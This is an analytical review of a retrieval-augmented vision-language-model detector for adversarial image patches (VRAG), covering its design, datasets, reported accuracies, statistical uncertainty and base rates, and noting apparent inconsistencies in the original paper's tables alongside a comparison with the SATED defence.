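Kazoom and colleagues tested square patches with sides of 25, 50, 55 and 65 pixels. If the image measures 224 by 224 pixels, the standard input size for many classifiers, each cell is 224/5 = 44.8 pixels wide before rounding and has an area of about 2,007 square pixels.

A 25-by-25-pixel patch covers 1.2% of the image. If it lies entirely inside one cell, it fills 31% of that cell. If it is centred where four cells meet, it fills only 8% of each. A 65-by-65-pixel patch covers 8.4% of the image and is wider than a cell, so it can fill one completely. Wherever it is placed, it covers at least 53% of some cell.

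| Patch width | Share of the image | Share of the best-covered cell, worst position | Share of the best-covered cell, best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 8% | 31% |
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 31% | 100% |
| 55 pixels | 6.0% | 38% | 100% |
| 65 pixels | 8.4% | 53% | 100% |

Grid lines often cut small patches. A randomly placed 25-pixel patch lies entirely within one cell only about a quarter of the time. These figures also assume square patches. A round patch of the same width has 79% of the area, and a triangle of the same width and height has half, so a 25-pixel triangle can fill at most 16% of a cell.

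Several experiments with ordinary objects suggest that retrieval works less well for objects that fill a small share of the picture. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) gave CLIP computer-generated pictures of one large object and three small ones. They then searched a set of single-object pictures for the one with the most similar embedding. With OpenAI's original CLIP, the search returned the large object 65% of the time and each small one between 9% and 17% of the time. Their explanation is that CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into equal tiles and combines information from all of them into one vector, so a large object gets more of the encoder's attention because it occupies more tiles.

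On this explanation, the grid helps because it makes the patch cover more of CLIP's tiles. In the common version of CLIP with tiles of 32 by 32 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 has 49 tiles, and a 25-pixel patch is smaller than one of them. CLIP's standard preprocessing enlarges a single cell to 224 by 224 before embedding it, which makes the patch 125 pixels wide, with the area of about 15 tiles. However, *QLIP* (2025) reports that training on pictures of a fixed size makes CLIP best at recognising features of one intermediate scale, so a blurry crop at five times its original size may not suit it. If the stored cells were enlarged in the same way, they are at least blurred in the same way.

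A patch cut by a grid line has another disadvantage, because each piece lies at the edge of its cell. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested how well CLIP names the objects in a photograph when one of them is in the middle or off to the side. One version of OpenAI's CLIP was right for 63% of the centred pictures and 32% of the off-centre ones, and a larger version for 94% and 77%. The gap persisted when they kept the object's size fixed. They traced it to the step that combines the tiles into one vector, which loses information about objects near the edge that the encoder had already picked up.

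Chew and colleagues also describe the usual preprocessing step, which scales the shorter side of a picture to 224 pixels and crops the longer side, keeping the centre. The cells of a 4:3 photograph are also 4:3, so if a detector embeds them this way, the crop removes the outer eighth of each cell on the left and on the right. A narrow patch on the border between two cells could be cropped out entirely. Padding the cells or stretching them into squares would avoid the problem.

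A crude calculation shows how coverage could interact with the threshold. Suppose that the embedding of a cell were simply a weighted average of the patch's embedding and the background's, where the weight a is the share of the cell that the patch covers. If both embeddings have length 1 and their cosine is 0.47, as for two unrelated photographs, the similarity between the cell and a stored copy of the patch is

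$$\frac{a + 0.47\,(1-a)}{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a)^2 + 2\cdot 0.47\,a(1-a)}}$$

For a = 0.31, the best case for the 25-pixel patch, this gives 0.72, so the detector misses the patch. For a = 0.53, the worst case for the 65-pixel patch, it gives 0.88, so the detector finds it. A patch would need to cover about 37% of a cell to reach 0.77.

Real embeddings are more complicated than this, and two things may help the detector with small patches. An attacker optimises a patch to dominate a classifier's output, so the patch may influence CLIP's embedding more than an ordinary object of the same size. And if the search also compares the new cell with stored cells, a partly covered cell can match another like it. In the experiments of Kazoom and colleagues, accuracy mostly rises with patch size, but with the best VLM it exceeds 90% even at 25 pixels. Either small patches pass the threshold more often than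 the calculation suggests, or the VLM can recognise them without a close match.

### What the vision-language model adds

A detector could stop after the search and flag every image in which at least one cell reaches the threshold. Kazoom and colleagues tested a retrieval-only version, which did much worse than the full system with examples in the prompt.

The search compares each cell without its surroundings, so a harmless cell showing part of a brightly patterned rug might have a cosine similarity of 0.80 to a colourful stored patch. The VLM receives the whole photograph, so it can recognise that the pattern continues across the floor, follows the perspective of the room and belongs to a rug. It can also detect that a colourful square on a road sign has a sharp border and does not fit the sign.

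The final prompt states that physical attacks place patches on images and tells the VLM that it is an expert at detecting them. It then gives examples of patches, examples of attacked images (two of each in the printed version) and the new image, and asks for a "yes" or "no" answer. Kazoom and colleagues compared this format with prompts that used an instruction alone, only patches as examples, only attacked images as examples, or an instruction to look for irregular regions before deciding. The combination of patches and attacked images, which shows the VLM both what the attacker adds and how the result looks in a scene, was the most accurate.

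The printed prompt includes neither the similarity scores nor the positions of the matching cells, so the VLM has to find the suspicious region again even though the search has already located it. A defender could draw a box around each matching cell or add an enlarged crop to the prompt. The one-word answer also gives the defender no confidence score to adjust, so τ is the main setting for balancing missed attacks against false alarms. Kazoom and colleagues plan to add a measure of uncertainty to the VLM's answers.

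All the examples in the prompt show attacks. Judging from the system diagram, the database contains no clean images, so the VLM never gets an example of a harmless picture that resembles an attack, such as the rug. The diagram also suggests, though Kazoom and colleagues do not claim this, that the search result is itself evidence, because an attacked image should usually produce matches and a clean one usually should not. If the prompt contains examples only when a cell passes the threshold, the VLM could do well by answering "yes" whenever it sees examples, without looking closely at the image. A simple test would be to give the VLM clean images together with retrieved attacks and count how often it still answers "no".

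If the detector declares an image clean whenever the search finds no matches, the VLM can correct false matches but cannot catch an attack that the search missed. A low threshold then makes sense because it passes more doubtful cases to the VLM. If the detector instead sends an image without matches to the VLM without examples, the VLM has to recognise an attack from its own training.

Kazoom and colleagues are also unclear about how many times the detector calls the VLM for each image. Their text describes a question about each region, but their pseudocode builds one prompt for the whole image. The printed prompt refers to "this image", which fits a single call better. So does the reported time of about two seconds per image, unless the calls run in parallel.

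The choice would affect both compute and errors. Suppose the VLM judged all 25 cells separately, and the detector flagged the image after any "yes". If the VLM wrongly flagged 1% of clean cells and its errors were independent, the detector would flag 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, of clean images. Asking only about cells that pass the threshold would reduce this rate. Judging the whole image in one call avoids accumulating errors across cells, but makes a small patch harder to see than in an enlarged cell.

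The VLM is easy to replace because the rest of the system connects to it only through the prompt. Besides Gemini 2.0, Kazoom and colleagues tried two models from Alibaba's Qwen family and UI-TARS-72B-DPO, ByteDance's model for understanding screen interfaces. A defender can run an open model such as UI-TARS on their own computers, while using Gemini requires sending each image to Google.

### Adding a new attack

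To add a new attack, the defender needs a copy of the patch, which they can generate with the attacker's method or cut out of an attacked photograph. They paste it onto a range of natural images at random positions and scales, divide the patched images into grids, and store the new embeddings with the patches and images. The existing entries don't change, and the next search can find the new examples.

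This takes little computation. According to Kazoom and colleagues, the work took 24.57 minutes with one worker (a single process) and 3.58 minutes with six. It divides well because each combination of patch and image is independent of the others. The speed-up of 6.86 is slightly more than six workers should provide, but the six-worker time varied by about half a minute between runs, which is enough to account for the difference. With one worker, each of the 3,500 pairs took about 0.42 seconds on average, so a defender who pasted a new patch onto 100 photographs could add it in about 42 seconds.

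However, larger databases can cause more false alarms. The score of a cell is its highest similarity to any stored entry, so a new entry can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a clean cell showing part of a rug scores 0.74. If the defender adds a patch whose similarity to that cell is 0.79, the cell's score rises to 0.79 and now passes the threshold τ. The search will still find the attacks it found before, but over time it will also flag more clean cells, which the VLM will have to reject. A defender who keeps adding attacks should therefore test the detector on clean images after each update and raise τ if necessary.

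New entries can also change the prompt for old attacks. If the prompt has room for only two patches and two attacked images, a new entry that is slightly more similar to the input can displace an example that helped the VLM more. Re-running a fixed set of old attacks after each update would reveal this.

The system does not report when a new kind of patch gets past the detector, so somebody has to notice the miss before the patch can be added to the database. Kazoom and colleagues hope to automate this step by using generative models to find and add patterns that the detector has missed.

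## What detection rates have been reported, and what do they measure?

Kazoom and colleagues report a top accuracy of 98% for VRAG with Gemini 2.0 and 95% with UI-TARS-72B-DPO. They tested it on images with digitally pasted patches and on photographs of printed ones. The results are fairly good evidence that examples in the prompt help a VLM recognise patches, but the published tables mix different kinds of accuracy, and some figures are inconsistent with each other.

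### The test images

The digital images come from ImageNet-Patch, a ready-made collection of attacks for testing image classifiers. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) optimised ten square patches, each 50 pixels wide and designed to make a classifier output one chosen class, such as "banana" or "typewriter keyboard". They optimised every patch against three networks at once, so that it would be more likely to fool other networks too, and pasted it onto 5,000 photographs. This produced 50,000 images, all attacked. Testing a classifier on these images is much faster than computing new attacks for it, but Pintor and colleagues describe the result as approximate, since attacking the classifier directly would measure its robustness more accurately.

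Kazoom and colleagues' test set differs from this collection because half of its 400 images are clean and its patches are 25 to 65 pixels wide. The researchers must therefore have resized the original patches or made new ones. New ones seem more likely because the attack is much stronger. Pintor and colleagues' patches reduced accuracy from about 70% to between 41% and 54% on three ordinary classifiers not used in the optimisation. In Kazoom and colleagues' experiments, a patch with a quarter of the area reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 97.5% to 7.5%. Optimising the patches against ResNet-50 itself would explain such a large drop.

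The photographs come from *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of 1,011 photographs of 60 adversarial patches printed on card. Twenty volunteers took them in public places with their phones, from various distances and angles, and each photograph shows exactly one patch. The patches are square or round, ten inches wide, and typically cover about 2% of the picture. They target object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. A successful patch makes the detector report something that is not there, such as a suitcase or a person. Kazoom and colleagues use the test portion of the dataset, which has 873 photographs of 54 patches.

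Every photograph in APRICOT contains a patch, so the dataset can be used to measure a detection rate but not a false-alarm rate. A detector that labeled every image "attacked" would score 100%. Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding clean pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, so that about 2.5% of the images contain an attack, but Kazoom and colleagues used only the attacked photographs.

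### Results by model, patch size and number of examples

The table gives VRAG's accuracy in per cent with zero, two and four retrieved examples in the prompt. The ImageNet-Patch columns cover attacks on ResNet-50.

| VLM | ImageNet-Patch, 25 pixels | ImageNet-Patch, 65 pixels | APRICOT, "65×65" column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 56.25 / 87.25 / 93.25 | 60.25 / 91.25 / 99.25 | 63.12 / 90.26 / 97.93 |
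| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 54.50 / 83.00 / 89.50 | 57.50 / 87.50 / 94.00 | 54.98 / 85.91 / 96.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.25 / 82.00 / 88.25 | 91.00 / 91.25 / 91.50 | 52.98 / 83.91 / 94.22 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 49.75 / 70.00 / 85.25 | 79.00 / 79.50 / 88.00 | 50.98 / 81.91 / 92.22 |

With no examples, Gemini 2.0 scores little better on ImageNet-Patch than the 50% expected from guessing. Adding two examples raises its score by 31 percentage points at either patch size, and adding two more raises it by another 6 to 8. These gains are far too large to be due to chance.

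By contrast, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 91.00% on 65-pixel patches without any examples, and four examples raise this by only half a point, or two images out of 400. Its zero-shot accuracy also rises from 60.00% at 50 pixels to 79.75% at 55 pixels, although the patch is only 10% wider. Gemini 2.0 and UI-TARS show no similar jump, and Gemini 2.0 is the most accurate of the four VLMs when given examples. Sampling error cannot explain the 30-point zero-shot gap between Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.0 on large patches. The two models may understand the question differently when it comes without examples, but this cannot be determined from the accuracy figures alone.

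The headline figures come from some of the best cases. Besides ResNet-50, Kazoom and colleagues tested patches on ResNeXt-50, EfficientNet and ViT-B-16. Averaged over the four classifiers and four patch sizes, accuracy with four examples is 95.3% for Gemini 2.0, 90.8% for UI-TARS, 89.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 85.8% for Qwen-VL-Plus. On the smallest patches, Gemini 2.0 scores between 91.25% and 93.50%.

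VRAG never uses the protected classifier, yet its scores differ between classifiers. With Gemini 2.0, four examples and 65-pixel patches, its accuracy ranges from 97.50% for EfficientNet to 99.25% for ResNet-50. The VLM's answers might vary from run to run, but that wouldn't explain why the retrieval-only version's scores also differ, since a search of fixed embeddings should return the same result every time for the same image. The test images therefore probably differ, as they would if Kazoom and colleagues optimised new patches for each classifier.

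### Two meanings of accuracy in one table

The ImageNet-Patch table also lists each classifier's accuracy without any defence. For ResNet-50, it is 97.5% on clean images and 7.5% under attack with 25-pixel patches. The second figure cannot come from the half-clean set of 400. Even if the attack fooled the classifier every time, it would still label 97.5% of the clean half correctly, and its accuracy over the whole set would be

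$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(97.5\% + 0\%) = 48.75\%$$

The 7.5% must be the share of attacked images that ResNet-50 labels correctly. VRAG does not label what a picture shows, so its figures in the same table must measure something else, apparently the share of images it correctly identifies as clean or attacked.

VRAG's best score, 99.25%, must be a pure detection score because it is too high to include ResNet-50's errors on clean images. ResNet-50 labels 97.5% of clean images correctly. If Kazoom and colleagues had counted a success whenever VRAG flagged an attacked image or ResNet-50 correctly labelled an unflagged clean one, the highest possible score would be (100% + 97.5%)/2 = 98.75%.

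Kazoom and colleagues' claim that VRAG with four examples nearly restores clean accuracy is therefore misleading. Flagging an attacked picture of a banana does not recover the label "banana". A system that rejects every attacked image and one that labels every attacked image correctly could both score 100% in this table, although only the second can keep working under attack.

The number of images behind the undefended figures is also unclear. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack with 50-pixel patches is 9.25%, which would be 18.5 out of 200 images. Perhaps the researchers attacked 400 images for this part of the experiment, which would make it 37. But the figure for 65-pixel patches, 6.95%, would be 27.8 out of 400, so it must be an average, a typing error or a result from yet another set.

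The clean accuracy of 97.5% is unusual too. Dubey and colleagues' plain ResNet-50 labelled only 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, and the best of the 15 classifiers that Pintor and colleagues examined in detail reached 83.8%. Kazoom and colleagues may have selected images that the classifiers already labelled correctly, or used an easier task with fewer classes. Testing only on correctly labelled images is a reasonable way to isolate an attack's effect, but the resulting accuracies can't be compared with ordinary ImageNet scores.

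### Comparison with older defences

Kazoom and colleagues compare VRAG with four older defences that try to repair the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail, ideally including some of the adversarial pattern. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a value based on its neighbours. SAC, introduced in *Segment and Complete* (2021) to protect object detectors rather than classifiers, finds and removes the pixels that belong to a patch. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to restore the attacked region.

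| Accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Patch (%) | No defence | JPEG compression | Spatial smoothing | SAC | Retrieval only, no VLM | VRAG, Gemini 2.0, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-pixel patches | 7.50 | 50.75 | 55.50 | 64.75 | 58.50 | 93.25 |
| 50-pixel patches | 9.25 | 51.75 | 58.25 | 66.75 | 59.75 | 93.75 |
| 55-pixel patches | 8.75 | 49.25 | 55.25 | 68.00 | 62.00 | 96.25 |
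| 65-pixel patches | 6.95 | 49.00 | 50.75 | 69.50 | 62.50 | 99.25 |

How effective the older defences appear depends on what these figures measure. JPEG compression, for example, scores 49.00% on 65-pixel patches. If this is ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked images after compression, then compression restored the correct label for many of them, since the undefended network labels only 6.95% correctly. If it is ResNet-50's accuracy on the half-clean set, compression restored almost none, since the clean half alone contributes up to 48.75 points. If Kazoom and colleagues used compression as a detector, it does no better than guessing.

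The first reading seems the most natural because the repair methods return an image for the classifier to label. On that reading, the table compares the share of attacked images that a classifier labels correctly with the share of all images that a detector sorts correctly. A user who only needs to know whether an image has been attacked would still prefer VRAG. For a user who needs the right label, the table gives the repair methods' accuracy but no comparable figure for VRAG.

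The results do not support Kazoom and colleagues' further claim that retrieval alone beats the older defences. On ImageNet-Patch, SAC scores 3 to 8.25 points higher than the retrieval-only version for all four classifiers at all four patch sizes. For EfficientNet and ViT-B-16, even spatial smoothing beats the retrieval-only version at three of the four sizes. On APRICOT, the retrieval-only version scores 69.64% in the 65-pixel column, above SAC's 52.80% but below DIFFender's 70.90%. The ImageNet-Patch table has no result for DIFFender.

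The repair methods' scores on APRICOT are even harder to interpret. Classification accuracy requires a correct label for each picture, but Braunegg and colleagues annotated only the patches and not the other objects in the scene. Kazoom and colleagues might instead have counted the photographs in which the patch no longer fooled an object detector. But when Braunegg and colleagues ran three object detectors on the photographs, the patch caused a false detection in only 38%, 31% and 17% of cases. Detectors with no defence would therefore score between 62% and 83% by this measure, while spatial smoothing scores at most 42.26% in the APRICOT table. The repair scores must measure something else, or come from a different object detector or a different attack.

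The patch detector that Braunegg and colleagues trained in 2019 would be a more informative comparison. They pasted digital patches onto COCO pictures, trained a standard object detector to find both patches and ordinary objects, and tested it on the same 873 photographs. It found 98.1% of the patches. A patch counted as found if the overlap of the predicted and true boxes was at least half of their combined area. The detector's average precision, which also takes false detections into account, was 94.3%.

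The 98.1% is not directly comparable with VRAG's 97.93%, because Braunegg and colleagues allowed their detector up to 100 boxes per photograph with no confidence cut-off. However, their detector also had to locate the patch. Unlike VRAG, it needed training, but its results suggest that APRICOT's patches are not especially hard to detect.

Adversarial patches may be easy to detect because they are conspicuous. As a control, Braunegg and colleagues trained another detector on non-adversarial patches of random noise. It found 97.9% of the APRICOT patches with an average precision of 93.6%, almost as good as the detector trained on real attacks. A detector can apparently learn to recognise brightly coloured squares and circles without training on adversarial inputs. The false detections with the highest scores were mostly colourful, highly textured objects. A VLM might rely on the same features.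 Testing VRAG on photographs of posters, stickers and patterned cushions would show whether it can distinguish an attack from a harmless colourful object.

### Irregularities in the APRICOT results

Kazoom and colleagues divide the APRICOT results into columns for 25-, 50-, 55- and 65-pixel patches, as they do for ImageNet-Patch. But each APRICOT photograph already contains one printed patch, whose size in the photograph depends on how far away the photographer stood. A patch covering 2% of the area would be about 32 pixels wide in a photograph scaled to 224 by 224 pixels.

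Every patch-size column seems to cover all 873 APRICOT photographs. One photograph out of 873 is 0.1145 percentage points, and all twelve of Gemini 2.0's APRICOT results are within 0.01 points of a percentage that a whole number of photographs would give. For example, 90.26% is 788 photographs out of 873. This would be very unlikely if the photographs had been grouped by patch size, with each column covering a different, smaller group. If every column does cover all 873, Kazoom and colleagues would have had to rescale the photographs or add digital patches of the stated sizes. If they added patches, the test was no longer purely about physical attacks.

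A more serious problem is that the APRICOT scores of the other three VLMs differ by the same amounts in all twelve combinations of patch size and number of examples. Compared with Qwen-VL-Plus, Qwen2.5-VL-72B always scores exactly 2.00 points higher and UI-TARS exactly 4.00 points higher. In the last column of the results table, for example, Qwen-VL-Plus, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and UI-TARS score 50.98, 52.98 and 54.98 without examples; 81.91, 83.91 and 85.91 with two; and 92.22, 94.22 and 96.22 with four.

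Separate tests of three models would not differ by the same amounts twelve times in a row. A gap of exactly 2.00 points would also equal 17.46 photographs, which is not a whole number. The UI-TARS percentages do correspond to whole numbers of photographs, but eleven of the twelve counts are multiples of 5, such as 480, 750 and 840, whereas chance would produce two or three.

The rows therefore look calculated from one another, perhaps by a spreadsheet formula left in by mistake. Only the models' raw answers could show what happened. Until someone publishes those or repeats the experiment, the APRICOT results for these three VLMs should carry little weight. The Gemini 2.0 row and the ImageNet-Patch results do not show this pattern.

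### Prompts, examples and distance measures

Kazoom and colleagues ran ablation experiments on ImageNet-Patch, varying one part of the system at a time to find out how much each contributes.

The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. A prompt with only an instruction scored 58.00%. A chain-of-thought prompt, which tells the model to reason in steps before it answers, scored 91.25%. The final prompt, with examples of both patches and attacked images, scored 98.00%.

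The chain-of-thought result is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the prompt included examples. As printed, the prompt has none and only asks the VLM to look for irregular regions before deciding. If it had none, one extra instruction added 33 points, and the retrieved examples added less than 7 points beyond that. But Kazoom and colleagues write that this prompt "further enhances" accuracy right after discussing prompts with examples, so it may have included some. Its score also matches Gemini 2.0's two-shot score on 65-pixel patches, which would fit a prompt with two examples but may be a coincidence. Running the chain-of-thought prompt both with and without examples would resolve the question.

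They also increased the number of examples from zero to six. Accuracy rose for all four VLMs, but examples beyond the fourth added little. This is useful for a defender because each additional picture makes the prompt longer and the answer slower and more expensive.

For the search, they compared four ways of measuring how close two CLIP embeddings are, with Gemini 2.0 making the final decision:

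| Measure | What it computes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | the cosine of the angle between the vectors | 98.00% |
| L2 distance | the straight-line distance | 89.75% |
| L1 distance | the sum of the differences between entries | 86.25% |
| Wasserstein distance | the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other | 84.25% |

The gap of 8.25 points between cosine similarity and L2 distance is surprising because the two are closely related. If both vectors have length 1, then

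$$\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

When embeddings are scaled to length 1, a higher cosine always means a smaller L2 distance, so both measures rank the stored examples in the same order. A cosine threshold of 0.77 then corresponds to an L2 distance of √(2 − 1.54) ≈ 0.68, and searches with these thresholds would return the same matches. The difference in results therefore probably arose because the researchers did not scale the embeddings before computing the distance, or because they chose a less suitable L2 threshold. The experiment supports using cosine similarity in this system, but it does not show that L2 distance is a worse measure for scaled embeddings.

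Choosing the best of several variants can also inflate the reported score if the same images are used to choose the variant and to test it. The paper reports running these experiments on ImageNet-Patch and does not mention separate images for tuning. With 400 images, chance can easily move a score by about a percentage point, so choosing among a handful of similar variants might add about that much, but it could not explain the difference between 58% and 98%.

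### Time per image

The paper also reports the processing time per image and compares it with accuracy:

| Defence | Seconds per image | Accuracy listed beside the time | Where the same accuracy appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.92 | 49.25% | ResNet-50, 55 pixels |
| Spatial smoothing | 0.97 | 55.25% | ResNet-50, 55 pixels |
| SAC | 1.58 | 68.00% | ResNet-50, 55 pixels |
| DIFFender | 7.98 | 70.90% | APRICOT, "65×65" column |
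| VRAG, Qwen-VL-Plus | 1.97 | 79.00% | ResNet-50, 65 pixels, zero-shot |
| VRAG, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.09 | 91.00% | ResNet-50, 65 pixels, zero-shot |
| VRAG, UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 2.17 | 95.00% | EfficientNet, 65 pixels, four-shot |
| VRAG, Gemini 2.0 | 2.25 | 98.00% | no exact match |

The last column shows where each accuracy appears to come from, based on matching it with the main results. If these matches are right, the comparison mixes patch sizes, classifiers, numbers of examples and even datasets, although Kazoom and colleagues describe it as an experiment on ImageNet-Patch. For ResNet-50 and 55-pixel patches, the four-shot accuracies are 87.25% for Qwen-VL-Plus, 90.50% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 89.75% for UI-TARS and 96.25% for Gemini 2.0. Under these shared conditions, UI-TARS no longer leads Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

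The times are also hard to compare. Compressing a small image as a JPEG normally takes a few thousandths of a second, so most of the 0.92 seconds must be spent on other work, such as loading the image or running the classifier. The time for Gemini 2.0 depends partly on the network connection and how busy Google's service is. If the two Qwen models ran without examples, their times don't include processing the example images.

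Still, about two seconds per image is plausible for a system that sends several pictures to a large VLM. At 2.25 seconds, one process can check 1,600 images an hour. This might be enough to screen photographs that users upload to a small website, but it is much too slow for a car, which has to react to a road sign within a fraction of a second.

### How precise is an accuracy of 98%?

A test on 400 images leaves some uncertainty even if nothing else is wrong with it. An accuracy of 98% means 392 correct answers. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of plausible true values, is

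$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With p̂ = 0.98 and n = 400, the 95% confidence interval runs from 96.1% to 99.0%. Small differences between the VLMs are therefore uncertain. On 65-pixel patches, for example, UI-TARS scores 94.00% (91.2% to 95.9%) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores 91.50% (88.4% to 93.9%), so their intervals overlap.

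The interval accounts only for random variation in the choice of similar images. It does not account for new kinds of patches or an attacker who knows about the detector, and Kazoom and colleagues tested neither.

An accuracy of 98% also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed attacks and how many were false alarms. The eight errors could all be missed attacks, which would mean a detection rate of 96% and no false alarms, or all false alarms, which would mean a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Kazoom and colleagues present confusion matrices, which count each kind of error, and report that more examples improve results on both clean and attacked images.

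If the errors were evenly split, with four missed attacks and four false alarms, the detection rate would be 98% and the false-alarm rate 2%. Each rate would be based on only 200 images, so the intervals would be wider. The detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 95.0% to 99.2%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.8% to 5.0%.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Half of the images in the test contain an attack, but in most real uses nearly all images are harmless. Imagine a service that receives 100,000 images, of which one in 1,000 carries an adversarial patch. With a detection rate of 98%, the detector flags 98 of the 100 attacked images. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of flags that are right is

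$$\frac{98}{98 + 1998} \approx 4.7\%$$

So a person who checks the flagged images will find about 20 harmless ones for every attack. The detector is still useful, because it narrows 100,000 images to about 2,100 and keeps almost all the attacks. But if the service automatically blocked every flagged image, nearly all the people affected would be innocent.

| Share of images with an attack | Share of flags that are right |
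|---|---|
| 50%, as in the ImageNet-Patch test | 98% |
| 2.5%, as in APRICOT combined with COCO | 56% |
| 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

If one input in 1,000 is an attack, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters much more than uncertainty about missed attacks. About 11% of flags would be correct if the true false-alarm rate were 0.8%, but only about 2% if it were 5.0%. Raising the detection rate from 98% to 100% would hardly change either figure.

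The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct at this attack rate. A test with 200 clean images is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on those images, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of 200 clean images about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images without a false alarm.

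## Is retrieval needed, or can pretrained models detect attacks without examples?

Gemini 2.0 did little better than guessing on ImageNet-Patch until Kazoom and colleagues added retrieved attacks to its prompt. This could mean that pretrained models need examples, or only that a short yes-or-no question is a poor way to prompt them. Several training-free defences store no attacks, and their results suggest that the wording of the question matters a lot.

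### Describing a patch in words

Jing, Wang and colleagues, in *False Positives Matter*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, describe a defence called SATED that finds patches and paints over them. It works in these steps:

1. A prompt tells a VLM what a patch is like: it covers a limited area, its purpose is to mislead a model, and its content and style do not belong to the scene.
2. The VLM scans the whole picture for regions that fit this description.
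3. For each candidate, the VLM works out what the region shows and whether it relates to its surroundings. If it does, the VLM reconsiders whether the region is really a patch.
4. The VLM outputs an explanation, a box and a point for each remaining patch, and an instruction for removing the patches.
5. SAM 2, a pretrained segmentation model, turns the boxes and points into exact outlines.
6. FLUX.1-fill, a pretrained image generator, follows the instruction and fills in the outlined areas.

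The context check in step 3 is meant to prevent false alarms. Older defences often mark faces and shop windows as patches and erase them.

SATED updates no weights, but its VLM is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL that another project, Seg-Zero, had already fine-tuned for segmentation. That fine-tuning did not involve attacks, but it trained the model to locate regions from a description, which is the main skill SATED needs.

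Jing and colleagues measured success mostly by mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors. An object detector gives each box a confidence score, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects with a correct box. Lowering the confidence cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the object classes. Suppose a picture shows two people, and the detector reports three boxes which, from most to least confident, are correct, wrong and correct. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first person and 2/3 when it finds the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83.

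The compact object detector YOLOv8n has an mAP of 96.4% on photographs of pedestrians. A patch labelled P1 lowers this to 68.5%. PAD, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, raises it only to 70.7%, while SATED raises it to 90.6%. With SATED, the mAP is at least 90.6% on all eleven patches in this comparison, but it is 80.8% on another patch, T-SEA, which is reported only in an ablation.

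In another ablation, Jing and colleagues filled the outlined areas with black instead of repairing them with the image generator, and the mAP for P1 was 83.8%. Finding the patch therefore accounts for about 15 of the 22 points that SATED gains, and the more natural repair accounts for the other 7.

They also measured how accurately each defence marks the patches. In the table, a patch counts as found if the defence marks at least half of it. A picture has a noticeable error if the wrongly marked area is more than a tenth of the correctly marked area. NutNet, a defence from 2024, looks for regions that are poorly reproduced by an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce images).

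| Patch | Defence | Marked pixels outside the patch | Pictures with a noticeable error | Patches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | PAD | 58.8% | 93.1% | 71.0% |
| P1 | NutNet | 89.9% | 95.1% | 7.7% |
| P1 | SATED | 0.5% | 1.0% | 81.4% |
| Flower | PAD | 61.5% | 87.5% | 55.2% |
| Flower | NutNet | 63.6% | 99.7% | 85.4% |
| Flower | SATED | 1.4% | 1.0% | 84.8% |
| Ivysaur | PAD | 56.9% | 88.2% | 56.5% |
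| Ivysaur | NutNet | 69.1% | 99.7% | 65.2% |
| Ivysaur | SATED | 3.7% | 4.9% | 64.7% |

SATED marks far fewer harmless regions than the other defences, but it still misses between 15% and 35% of the patches. It most often misses the Ivysaur patch, a picture of a cartoon character. Perhaps a VLM is more likely to treat a recognisable picture as part of the scene, although patch size may also matter.

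The context check explains little of SATED's advantage. If the test set had 288 pictures, which fits the percentages of pictures, the check reduced the number with noticeable errors from 37 to 28 out of 1,152 attacked pictures (288 for each of four patches). It had a clearer effect on the marked pixels: for one patch, the share of marked pixels outside the patch fell from 6.7% to 2.5%. But even without the check, SATED made far fewer such errors than PAD or NutNet.

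These figures come from attacked pictures, so they do not measure the false-alarm rate on clean ones. SATED leaves YOLOv8n's mAP on clean pictures almost unchanged, at 96.9%, but Jing and colleagues point out that a defence can erase harmless regions without lowering mAP. They also report that an adaptive attack on SATED had "almost no attack effect", but give neither the attack's design nor its results. This is poor evidence, because weak adaptive attacks have made several earlier defences look robust.

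### Do examples help with new attacks?

Jing and colleagues argue that in-context examples and fine-tuning on attacks both generalise poorly and struggle with novel attacks, so they chose a written description instead. Kazoom and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since retrieved examples made Gemini 2.0 far more accurate.

Neither paper tests the other's claim. Jing and colleagues did not test whether adding examples to SATED's prompt helps or hurts. Kazoom and colleagues did not try a prompt that describes patches as fully as SATED's does. Their chain-of-thought prompt comes closest, but it may have included examples.

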